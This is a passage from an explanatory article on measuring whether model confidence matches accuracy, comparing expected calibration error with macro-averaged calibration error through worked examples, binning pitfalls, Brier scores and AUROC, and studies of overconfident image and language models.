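# Macro-averaged calibration error and expected calibration error as measures of whether model confidence matches accuracy

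## Confidence, accuracy and what it means for them to match

Many machine-learning systems give each answer a *confidence*, a number from 0 to 1 meant as the chance that the answer is correct. An image classifier may label a photograph "cat" with confidence 0.93, and a language model may answer a history question with confidence 0.8. Expected calibration error (ECE) and macro-averaged calibration error (MacroCE) both measure how well these numbers match the record of right and wrong answers. ECE, the more common of the two, compares confidence with accuracy over groups of answers. Si, Zhao, Min and Boyd-Graber proposed MacroCE in 2022 as an alternative that measures the error on each answer separately. The two measures can rank the same models differently because of the distinction between calibration and discrimination, which weather forecasters drew decades earlier.

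### Where a confidence number comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Long answers get small products whether or not they are good, so researchers often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. The method needs access to the model's internals, which many commercial models do not offer. It also does not quite measure the probability that an answer is correct, because it uses the probabilities of tokens, as Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER*. A model that could phrase the right answer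 in four equally likely ways would give each phrasing a probability of at most a quarter.

One can also ask a model to state its confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option questions and asked for a letter and a probability from 0 to 100, with 25 meaning a pure guess. This method works on any model that follows instructions, though the result changes with the wording of the prompt.

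Confidence can also be measured by agreement among repeated samples. The researcher puts the same question to the model K times and uses the share of runs that gave the most common answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, write this as (1/K) Σ 1[aᵢ = â], where â is the most common answer and 1[aᵢ = â] is 1 if run i gave that answer and 0 otherwise. If four runs out of five agree, the confidence is 0.8. This method requires K runs instead of one, and it assigns a confidence of 1 to a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

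These numbers can differ. A model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated percentages are poorly calibrated, or the reverse, so a calibration result applies to a particular combination of model and method for measuring confidence. Finlay and colleagues also distinguish the confidence a model states before working on a question, which estimates the chance that it will solve the question, from the confidence it states afterwards, which estimates the chance that its particular answer is right.

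Accuracy alone doesn't show which answers to distrust. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time, but only one has lower confidence on its mistakes than on its correct answers. Only that model's confidence helps a user find the mistakes. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that a system can respond to low confidence by sending the question to a stronger model, declining to answer, asking for human review, or using more computation. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when its vision network has low confidence about an obstacle, and a diagnostic network that refers doubtful cases to a doctor.

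People do not always respond to a model's reported confidence as designers hope. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment in which participants made decisions with a language model's help and saw its uncertainty at different levels of detail. Participants agreed with the model more often when they saw uncertainty for each token. When they saw uncertainty for relations within the answer, they clicked fewer links, ran fewer web searches, and reported relying more on both the model and its uncertainty display. Wrong confidence scores do more harm when users rely on them instead of checking the answer.

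### Calibration and discrimination

A model is *calibrated* if, among the answers to which it gives confidence p, a share p are correct, for every value p that it uses:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

If a model is calibrated, 80 of every 100 answers it gives at 0.8 confidence should be right. If fewer are right, the model is overconfident at that level, and if more are, it is underconfident. Calibration in this sense is a property of groups of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.7 is off by 0.3 if the answer is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. But ten answers at 0.7 are perfectly calibrated as a group if seven of them are right, an example from *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025). ECE measures error over groups of answers, while MacroCE measures it on individual answers.

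*Discrimination* is how far confidence is higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. Calibration does not guarantee it, and a small example makes that plain. Take ten answers, six of them correct, and three ways of assigning confidence to them:

- FLAT gives every answer 0.6.
- GRADED gives 0.8 to five answers, four of them correct, and 0.4 to the other five, two of them correct.
- EXTREME turns GRADED's 0.8s into 1 and its 0.4s into 0.

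Ten answers would be far too few to establish calibration in a real test, so this example assumes that the same shares would hold over a very long run.

| Assignment | Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAT | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| GRADED | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | Yes |
| | 0.4 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | |
| EXTREME | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | No |
| | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | |

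FLAT is calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. It requires only the base accuracy, which is the share of all answers that are correct. GRADED is calibrated and also discriminates between right and wrong answers. EXTREME sorts the answers into the same two groups as GRADED, but neither of its confidence values matches the accuracy of its group. One in five of its "certain" answers is wrong, and two in five of its "hopeless" ones are right. ECE and MacroCE evaluate these three assignments differently.

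The differences between FLAT, GRADED and EXTREME matter to a user deciding which answers to check. Suppose a check costs $1 and always catches a mistake, while a missed mistake costs $4. Checking is then worthwhile when confidence is below 0.75. A user with FLAT checks all ten answers, for a total cost of $10. A user with GRADED or EXTREME checks only the lower five and misses one mistake, for a total of $9. If a missed mistake costs $10 instead, the threshold rises to 0.9. Users of FLAT and GRADED then check everything, for a total of $10, but a user who believes EXTREME still leaves the upper five unchecked, for a total of $15. The order of the confidence values is enough to choose which answers to check first, but deciding how many to check also requires the values themselves to be accurate.

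### Reliability diagrams and temperature scaling

Real models produce many different confidence values, so few answers share the same one. Researchers therefore sort answers into *bins*, groups with similar confidence, and compute the accuracy in each. A *reliability diagram* plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. A bin lies on the diagonal if the two are equal, below it if the model is overconfident, and above it if the model is underconfident.

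In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each before attempting it. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly posed, 87 remained, and the model solved nine. The success rate was lower than the stated confidence in every bin, so every point on a reliability diagram falls below the diagonal. The 42 problems with confidence in the 0.50s had a success rate of 0.048, and the eight in the 0.80s had a success rate of 0.375. The top bin holds only one problem, which the model did not solve. A plain reliability diagram would hide this small sample because it does not show how many answers are in each bin.

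Older networks also showed this kind of overconfidence. Guo and colleagues found that a five-layer image network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had confidence well above its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute much of the overconfidence in language models to the later stages of training, which teach models to follow instructions and produce answers that human raters prefer. Before those stages, models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

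*Temperature scaling*, the remedy that Guo and colleagues recommended, divides the network's raw scores for the possible answers by one number T before turning them into probabilities. The engineer fits T on a separate set of labelled examples, choosing the value that makes the correct labels most probable. If two options stand at 0.9 and 0.1, T = 2 brings them to 0.75 and 0.25. The leading option stays in the lead, so accuracy does not change, and Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling of the scores has this property. (The "temperature" setting that controls randomness in a chatbot's text is the same operation, with T set by hand.)

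### The Brier score and AUROC

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. FLAT has six gaps of 0.4 and four of 0.6, so its score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. GRADED scores 0.20 and EXTREME scores 0.30.

Glenn Brier introduced the score in 1950 because he wanted a penalty that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, according to the history in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) by Waghmare and Ziegel. A *proper scoring rule* is a score with this virtue: its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. For the Brier score the algebra is short. If the true chance is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected penalty is

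q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p = q. The second does not depend on what the forecaster reports. With q = 0.6 it is 0.24, which is FLAT's score. GRADED scores lower because it splits the answers into groups with different chances of being correct, and the average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.4 × 0.6 is 0.20. There are other proper rules, such as the logarithmic score, and Waghmare and Ziegel warn that two proper rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

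The Brier score thus mixes calibration with discrimination. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) gives the standard decomposition of the score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always reports the base accuracy. Discrimination is how much that score improves if the forecaster reports each group's accuracy instead. Miscalibration is how much worse the model scores than if it had reported those group accuracies.

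| Assignment | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAT | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| GRADED | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.708 |
| EXTREME | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.708 |

A Brier score alone is therefore weak evidence about calibration. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat lower Brier scores as better calibration and conclude that their most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. But its score and that of Claude Opus 4.6, which they ranked first for calibration, were both 0.103 to three decimals, and equal totals don't show how the components compare. Their better-supported result is that five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%.

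Looking at miscalibration alone can mislead, because recalibration can reduce it while making predictions worse. Resin re-examined how one recalibration method performed on seven image classifiers. The method replaces each confidence with the observed frequency in its bin. On one standard set of images, it cut the miscalibration component to about a seventh of its original value, but raised the share of misclassified images from 4.9% to 11.0% and more than doubled the Brier score.

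*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. The ten answers form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Under GRADED, the correct answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so AUROC is (12 + 10/2) / 24 = 0.708. EXTREME keeps the same order and therefore has the same AUROC. FLAT ties every pair, which gives 0.5.

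AUROC depends only on how confidence scores are ordered, so it can compare sources of confidence that use different scales. Del and colleagues used it for that reason on three open reasoning models. On mathematics tasks, stated confidence from one run had an average AUROC of 0.713, which rose to 0.814 when stated confidence was averaged over eight runs. Combining stated confidence with agreement between runs gave 0.842 with only two runs.

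### One without the other in real models

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was clearly overconfident on the 87 conjectures. Its mean stated probability was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine (0.103). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. Its AUROC was nevertheless 0.714. The 17 problems that it rated at 0.75 or higher included four of the nine solutions, and the remaining 70 included five. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would therefore have done well to start with those rated highest, but not to take the probabilities at face value when planning. The evidence for the ranking is weaker than the evidence for overconfidence, because the ranking rests on only nine successes, some of which used the same argument.

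Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report the opposite case in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward for correct answers minus a Brier penalty on its stated confidence. Calibration improved during training, but AUROC did not rise. The Brier penalty in principle rewards discrimination too, but this kind of training adjusts only the confidence values that the model actually produces, and Qwen3-8B began with nearly all of its answers at a few high values. Training changed how often the model used each of those values, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy, but did not teach it to give wrong answers lower confidence. Average confidence still matched accuracy only roughly. From one mathematics benchmark to a harder one, accuracy fell by 39.1% and mean confidence by only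 9.7%.

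## How expected calibration error is computed and how binning distorts it

Expected calibration error turns a reliability diagram into a single number. Each bin contributes the distance between its accuracy and its mean confidence, and bins with more answers count for more:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their mean confidence. The best score is 0. Guo and colleagues credited the measure to a 2015 paper by Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, and used it with 15 bins of equal width to compare recalibration methods. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues found that version was still the most popular.

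The formula estimates the average of |P(correct | confidence = p) − p| over all the confidence values a model uses, which Roelofs and colleagues call the *true calibration error*. A finite test usually cannot measure this directly because few answers share exactly the same confidence, so bins can only approximate it.

ECE normally covers only the answer the model chose. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a diagnostic system that assigns 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to a long list of other conditions. ECE would include only the 50%, even though the accuracy of the 10% also matters to the patient.

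### A worked example

This example uses ten bins of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, and so on). In Guo and colleagues' convention, a bin includes its upper edge but not its lower one, so a confidence of 0.6 belongs to the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. The first bin must also include 0, which would otherwise have no bin. The results for the three assignments of confidence from the previous section are as follows.

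| Assignment | Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAT | 0.5–0.6 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| GRADED | 0.7–0.8 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.3–0.4 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| EXTREME | 0.9–1 | 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| | 0–0.1 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Adding up the last column gives an ECE of 0 for FLAT, 0 for GRADED and 0.3 for EXTREME. FLAT gets a perfect score even though its confidence is the same for every answer.

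If all ten of EXTREME's answers are in a single bin, their mean confidence is 0.5 and their accuracy is 0.6, so ECE is 0.1. This is two thirds lower than before, although the answers and confidence values are the same. The upper five answers are overconfident by 0.2 and the lower five are underconfident by 0.4. These errors partly cancel in a single bin because ECE averages within the bin before taking the absolute value.

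For a fixed set of answers, splitting a bin can raise ECE or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. If a model is overconfident in every bin, or underconfident in every bin, ECE equals the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy, however many bins there are. For example, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's success rate on the open conjectures was below its stated confidence in every bin, so its ECE is 0.617 − 0.103 = 0.514. The number of bins matters for models that are overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

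### Errors that cancel within a bin

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning never overstates the true calibration error but can greatly understate it. For any fixed set of bins, they construct a case where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. In each bin, the model's confidence is far too high for about half the answers and far too low for the rest, so the errors cancel in the bin's average.

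To see how much a real network's score depends on this, they took an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and recalibrated it with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the model's raw scores to probabilities. They used 20,000 images to fit the curve, 5,000 to choose bins with equal numbers of answers, and 25,000 to measure the error. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Their main measure is the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does, but they report the same pattern for ECE.

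Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, object to a different kind of cancellation. They applied temperature scaling to a question-answering model and found that every confidence value on the HotpotQA dataset fell between 0.1 and 0.5. Correct and wrong answers then shared bins, where underconfidence on the correct ones offset overconfidence on the wrong ones.

Si and colleagues attribute this to binning, but it also happens when every answer has the same confidence. FLAT gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, and its errors of 0.4 on the six correct answers exactly offset its errors of 0.6 on the four wrong ones. Finer bins can separate an answer at 0.72 from one at 0.78, but not two answers at 0.6. Only putting each answer in its own bin would prevent the offsetting, and that would raise FLAT's ECE from 0 to 0.48. As Si and colleagues note, ECE with one answer per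 bin equals the average error on individual answers, which is the starting point for MacroCE.

Cancellation can also improve a model's score when the model gets worse. Sakai (2024), in *Evaluating System Responses Based On Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, gives an example with nine questions, sorted by confidence into three bins of three. The model's confidence is 0.4 for every answer in the first bin, 0.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third. One of the answers at 0.4 is wrong, and Sakai raises its confidence to 0.6 without changing anything else.

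| Bin | Correct | Mean confidence before | Gap before | Mean confidence after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest three | 2 of 3 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.467 | 0.200 |
| Middle three | 2 of 3 | 0.600 | 0.067 | 0.600 | 0.067 |
| Highest three | 3 of 3 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| **ECE** | | | **0.178** | | **0.156** |

The model is now more confident in a mistake, and its ECE has improved. The lowest bin was underconfident as a group, so any increase in confidence there narrows the gap, even on the wrong answer. The Brier score, which is calculated from each answer separately, worsens from 0.187 to 0.209. Sakai also gives the opposite case, in which lowering the confidence on a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.4 improves ECE from 0.089 to 0.078 because the bin is overconfident as a group.

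Whether the reversal appears depends on the bins. With ten bins of equal width, the same change to the wrong answer raises ECE from 0.178 to 0.244. The wrong answer leaves its old bin, where two correct answers remain at 0.4, with a gap of 0.6. Equal-width bins can still produce a reversal with other data. If two wrong answers have confidence 0.4 and three correct ones have 0.6, raising one of the wrong answers to 0.6 lowers ECE from 0.4 to 0.2.

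### Error that appears by chance

Narrow bins hide less error than wide ones, but they hold fewer answers, so chance has a larger effect on the accuracy measured in each bin. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers a confidence of 0.8 each, exactly eight will be correct only about 30% of the time, and the average gap between accuracy and confidence will be about 0.10. With 100 answers in the bin, the average gap is about 0.03, and with 1,000 it is about 0.01. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so gaps in different bins don't cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero in almost any real test.

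Finite samples thus raise ECE, while pooling lowers it. Roelofs and colleagues measured the net effect by simulation, using the outputs of ten image classifiers that covered four network designs and three image collections. For each classifier, they fitted one smooth curve to the distribution of confidence values and another to the relation between confidence and accuracy. Together, the curves determine the true calibration error exactly. They then drew artificial test sets from the curves, computed ECE on each, and compared the average with the true value. Like Kumar and colleagues, they used the root mean squared gap, so their percentages are not directly comparable with ordinary ECE.

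The bias could be upward or downward. The number of bins that minimised it grew with the sample size. The overestimate was worst for perfectly calibrated models, because their true error is zero and every chance gap between confidence and accuracy adds to the score. With 5,000 answers, such a model could score about 2%. With 200 answers, a score of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on the distribution of the model's confidence values.

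Roelofs and colleagues also examined how many answers are needed to detect miscalibration. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a model whose confidence values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, detecting a true calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500 answers, the test could reliably detect only errors above 10%. Based on these figures, a 200-question benchmark such as ConfidenceBench could detect only large miscalibration.

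This makes small differences in published scores hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues report that temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26% on one image dataset, while a more flexible method reduced it to 1.32%. The drop from 16.53% is far too large to be caused by binning, but the difference between 1.26% and 1.32% could easily be. Chance error also complicates Kumar and colleagues' ImageNet result. Finer bins each hold fewer examples, so a score that rises with the number of bins may reflect error that coarser bins hid, chance, or both.

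### Where the bin edges fall

A tiny change in confidence can produce a large change in ECE. In FLAT, all ten answers have a confidence of 0.6, and ECE is 0. Raising the six correct answers to 0.601 moves them into the next bin, where accuracy is 1 and the gap is 0.399. The four wrong answers remain in the original bin, where accuracy is now 0 and the gap is 0.6, so ECE rises to 0.479. If the four wrong answers are instead lowered to 0.599, all ten answers stay in the same bin and ECE is 0.0004. The two versions are practically identical to a user, and both raise AUROC from 0.5 to 1 because every correct answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

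The bins are only partly responsible. The true calibration error, which treats every distinct confidence value separately, also jumps to about 0.48 after either change. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the true calibration error is free of jumps at a given model only if it equals the average gap between the model's confidence and each individual input's own chance of being correct, which means that grouping inputs by confidence hides no error. FLAT fails this condition badly because its single group mixes answers that are certain to be right with answers that are certain to be wrong. The paper also proves that an arbitrarily small change can make the true calibration error jump up, but not down.

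Binning determines which of these jumps appear in the score. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases, about half of them positive, with a model that gave the positives a probability just above 0.5 and the negatives one just below. With an odd number of bins, the middle bin contains both groups and ECE is close to 0. With an even number, a bin edge at 0.5 separates the groups and ECE is close to 0.5. As they increased the number of bins from 1 to 100, the score alternated between these two values.

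For a model with finitely many possible inputs, jumps occur only where the model gives different inputs exactly the same confidence. This happens rarely with a network that outputs long decimals, but very often with a language model that states its confidence in round percentages or that uses only a few values as Qwen3-8B did.

Having only a few distinct values should make calibration easier to measure. As Kumar and colleagues point out, the calibration error of a model with a limited set of outputs is measurable, because one can compute the accuracy at each value directly. Standard bins throw this advantage away. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at each of three confidence values:

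| Confidence | Correct out of 100 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 95 | 0.10 too low |
| 0.90 | 80 | 0.10 too high |
| 0.95 | 85 | 0.10 too high |

Treating each value as its own bin gives an ECE of 0.10. With ten equal-width bins that include their upper edges, 0.85 and 0.90 share a bin, their errors cancel, and ECE is 0.033. If the bins include their lower edges instead, 0.90 shares a bin with 0.95 and ECE is 0.10 again. Papers seldom mention which edge their bins include, but here that choice changes ECE by a factor of three. For models like this, it is sensible to use one bin per stated value and report the number of answers in each.

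### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

Equal-width binning divides the confidence scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. Equal-mass binning sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into groups of equal size. The two differ most when confidence values cluster, as they do for accurate classifiers. On the two easier image collections that Roelofs and colleagues studied, most answers fell into the top equal-width bin, leaving too few in the lower bins to estimate accuracy reliably. In their tests, equal-mass binning gave a smaller bias for all three binned measures. The advantage was consistent but smaller on ImageNet, where confidence is more spread out.

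*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several centres, uses 15 equal-mass bins because equal-width bins can be empty at high confidence when one class is rare. It computes ECE separately for each held-out group of images and then averages the results, since pooling groups with different cancer rates would let overestimates in one group cancel underestimates in another. Because ECE depends on the bins, the study also fits a curve relating predicted to actual probabilities, which requires no binning. The curve's slope is 1 for a calibrated model and below 1 for an overconfident one.

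Equal-mass binning can give more than one ECE for the same data when many answers share the same confidence. In Sakai's example after the change, two answers have confidence 0.4 and four have 0.6, so the lowest bin, which holds three answers, must include one of the four at 0.6. ECE is 0.156 if that answer is wrong and 0.333 if it is correct. Nothing in the data determines which one is included, so the result depends on how the software orders ties.

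### Corrected and smoothed versions

Several repairs keep ECE's aim of comparing confidence with average accuracy. *Debiased* estimates subtract the error that chance alone would produce. The method comes from weather forecasting, and Kumar and colleagues apply it to squared gaps. For a bin with k answers, confidence s and observed accuracy a, the corrected value is

(a − s)² − a(1 − a) / (k − 1)

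If nine of ten answers given at 0.8 confidence are correct, the squared gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.01. The correction subtracts 0.9 × 0.1 / 9, which is also 0.01, leaving 0. The corrected value for a single bin can be negative, but for a calibrated model it averages to zero over many samples.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of answers needed for a given relative precision grows roughly in proportion to the number of bins without the correction, but only with the square root of the number of bins when the correction is used. Going from 25 bins to 100 with the correction therefore requires about twice as many answers instead of four times as many. For the absolute gaps in ordinary ECE, they offer a similar correction that worked well in experiments but has no such proof. Neither correction recovers errors that cancelled inside a bin, because both estimate the error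 that remains after binning.

Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins from the data. Their method assumes that a reasonable model's accuracy should not fall as its confidence rises. It starts with one bin and adds more, stopping just before accuracy would fall from one bin to the next. With equal-mass bins, its average bias on simulated versions of the ten classifiers was 31% smaller than that of the debiased estimate, though the debiased estimate did better for perfectly calibrated models.

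They also used both their measure and standard ECE to choose the best of three recalibration methods for each of the ten classifiers. They chose the right method three times with standard ECE and seven times with their own measure. The comparison favours their measure somewhat, because every curve they fitted to define the right choice had accuracy rising with confidence, which the measure assumes. When that assumption fails, the measure can use too few bins. In the example with 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, accuracy already falls from the lower half of the answers to the upper half if the ties split evenly, so the measure would use one bin and give an error of 0.033 instead of 0.10.

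Smoothing does away with bins altogether. *Logit-smoothed ECE*, which Chidambaram and colleagues introduced, works as follows:

1. Convert each confidence p to its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
2. Pick an answer at random, add a small random number to its log-odds, and convert the result back to a probability t.
3. Estimate the accuracy at t as a weighted average over all answers, giving the most weight to those with the closest log-odds.
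4. Repeat many times (they used 10,000 draws) and average the gap between t and the estimated accuracy.

Each answer's influence fades gradually with distance, so there are no bin edges for an answer to cross, and small changes in the model's scores provably produce only small changes in the result. In a simulation with probabilities just above and below 0.5, the smoothed score stayed near zero unless the added noise was very large. The smoothed score treats nearly equal confidence values as equal, as a user would. *Smoothed ECE*, which Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed in 2023, is similar, but it smooths the gaps between confidence and correctness on the probability scale and sets the amount of smoothing by a fixed rule.

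The amount of smoothing acts like bin width, since too much hides error and too little lets in noise. A poor choice can badly bias the estimate. Roelofs and colleagues tested an earlier smoothing method from 2020 and found that it had by far the largest bias on realistic confidence values, although it was the best method for perfectly calibrated models.

### How much the bins matter in practice

Chidambaram and colleagues designed their smoothed measure mainly as a check on ordinary ECE. They compared the two on three standard image datasets, using a range of pretrained networks and between 1 and 100 bins. ECE barely changed with the number of bins and stayed close to both logit-smoothed ECE and Błasiok and Nakkiran's version. On the two smaller datasets, the choice of measure did not affect which network was best calibrated. They conclude that the jumps may not be a problem for real models,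 but note that their evaluation was far from comprehensive.

This seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues, who saw the error at least double with finer bins. The results probably differ because the two groups tested different kinds of model. A score can be nearly the same with one bin as with 100 only if nearly all the gaps between confidence and accuracy run in the same direction, as they do for a network that is overconfident throughout. Kumar and colleagues' network had already been recalibrated, which removes the consistent error and leaves smaller errors in both directions that cancel when they fall in the same bin. The choice of bins therefore matters least when ECE is large and one-sided, and most when researchers compare methods that have all brought it close to zero. The results from image networks are also weak evidence about language models that state round percentages, because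 image networks rarely assign the same confidence to two predictions.

Si and colleagues' results fit this pattern. In an appendix, they compare equal-width and equal-mass ECE for two versions of their question-answering model on four datasets. Before temperature scaling, the two schemes agree to the first decimal in all eight cases. The model was overconfident almost everywhere. On one dataset, their figures imply a mean confidence of 65.6% and an accuracy of 35.2%, and the difference of 30.4 points is exactly the ECE they report. After temperature scaling, the two schemes differ slightly, with the largest differences being 4.0 against 4.3 points and 2.7 against 3.2 points. Temperature scaling had lowered these two scores from 27.1 and 48.2, so the choice between equal-width and equal-mass bins cannot explain why ECE improved so much while MacroCE hardly changed.

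## How macro-averaged calibration error is computed

Si and colleagues first removed the bins from ECE, which gives the *instance-level calibration error* (ICE). They then gave correct and wrong answers equal weight, which gives MacroCE.

### Removing the bins

ICE is the average distance between an answer's confidence and its outcome:

ICE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − pᵢ|

ICE takes the absolute difference between pᵢ and yᵢ for each answer, then averages these differences. As in the Brier score, pᵢ is the confidence of answer i and yᵢ is its correctness (1 or 0). Si and colleagues took the absolute value before averaging so that errors could not cancel, as they can within a bin.

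For the ten answers used in the earlier sections, the calculation goes as follows:

- FLAT has six errors of 0.4 and four of 0.6, so its ICE is 4.8 / 10 = 0.48.
- GRADED has four errors of 0.2 and one of 0.8 in its upper group, and two of 0.6 and three of 0.4 in its lower group. Its ICE is 4.0 / 10 = 0.40.
- EXTREME has three errors of 1 and none on the other seven answers, so its ICE is 0.30.

FLAT and GRADED are both calibrated and both have an ECE of 0, yet they have the two highest ICE values.

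ICE equals equal-mass ECE with one answer per bin, but the two measure different things. The accuracy of a one-answer bin is just that answer's outcome, 0 or 1, which is not a useful estimate of the chance that such answers are correct. Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023) faced the same problem in *TCE* when they looked for the best possible bins. One bin per data point reproduces every outcome exactly, so minimizing the estimation error would always lead to that choice. They avoided this by requiring that the estimated probabilities never fall as the model's predictions rise.

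More data doesn't bring ICE closer to ECE. Suppose a model's confidence p is exactly right, so that a share p of the answers are correct. Those answers have an error of 1 − p, and the remaining share 1 − p have an error of p. The average error is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is 0.32 at a confidence of 0.8 and 0.48 at 0.4, and the average of the two is GRADED's 0.40. With a million answers in the same proportions, GRADED's ICE would still be 0.40. A calibrated model can reach an ICE of 0 only if all its confidence values are 0 or 1. Removing the bins therefore changes what the score measures as well as how researchers estimate it, because ICE, unlike ECE, counts calibrated uncertainty as error.

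### Giving correct and wrong answers equal weight

Si and colleagues objected that ICE depends heavily on the model's accuracy. If most answers are correct, raising every confidence value lowers ICE even though it makes the model more confident in its mistakes. For example, if a model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.9 and 90 are correct, its ICE is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Raising every confidence to 1 reduces ICE to 0.10, because the error falls by 0.1 on each of the 90 correct answers and rises by 0.1 on each of the ten wrong ones.

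The remedy is to average the two kinds of answer separately. With n₊ correct answers and n₋ wrong ones,

ICE₊ = (1/n₊) Σ (1 − pᵢ), summed over the correct answers

ICE₋ = (1/n₋) Σ pᵢ, summed over the wrong answers

MacroCE = ½ (ICE₊ + ICE₋)

In the example with 100 answers, raising every confidence from 0.9 to 1 lowers ICE₊ from 0.1 to 0 and raises ICE₋ from 0.9 to 1, so MacroCE stays at 0.5.

Macro-averaging means computing a score within each class and then taking the unweighted mean of the scores. Here the two classes are correct answers and wrong answers. Ordinary ICE weights the two class scores by the base accuracy a: ICE = a × ICE₊ + (1 − a) × ICE₋. ICE and MacroCE are therefore equal when exactly half of the answers are correct.

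| Assignment | ICE₊ (6 correct) | ICE₋ (4 wrong) | ICE | MacroCE | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAT | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.48 | 0.500 | 0 |
| GRADED | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.40 | 0.417 | 0 |
| EXTREME | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.30 | 0.292 | 0.30 |

EXTREME ranks last by ECE and first by MacroCE. GRADED and EXTREME have the same error on correct answers, so their MacroCE differs only because of the wrong answers. Compared with GRADED, EXTREME lowers the confidence of three wrong answers from 0.4 to 0 and raises that of one from 0.8 to 1.

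A little algebra gives a form that is easier to interpret:

MacroCE = ½ − ½ × (mean confidence on correct answers − mean confidence on wrong answers)

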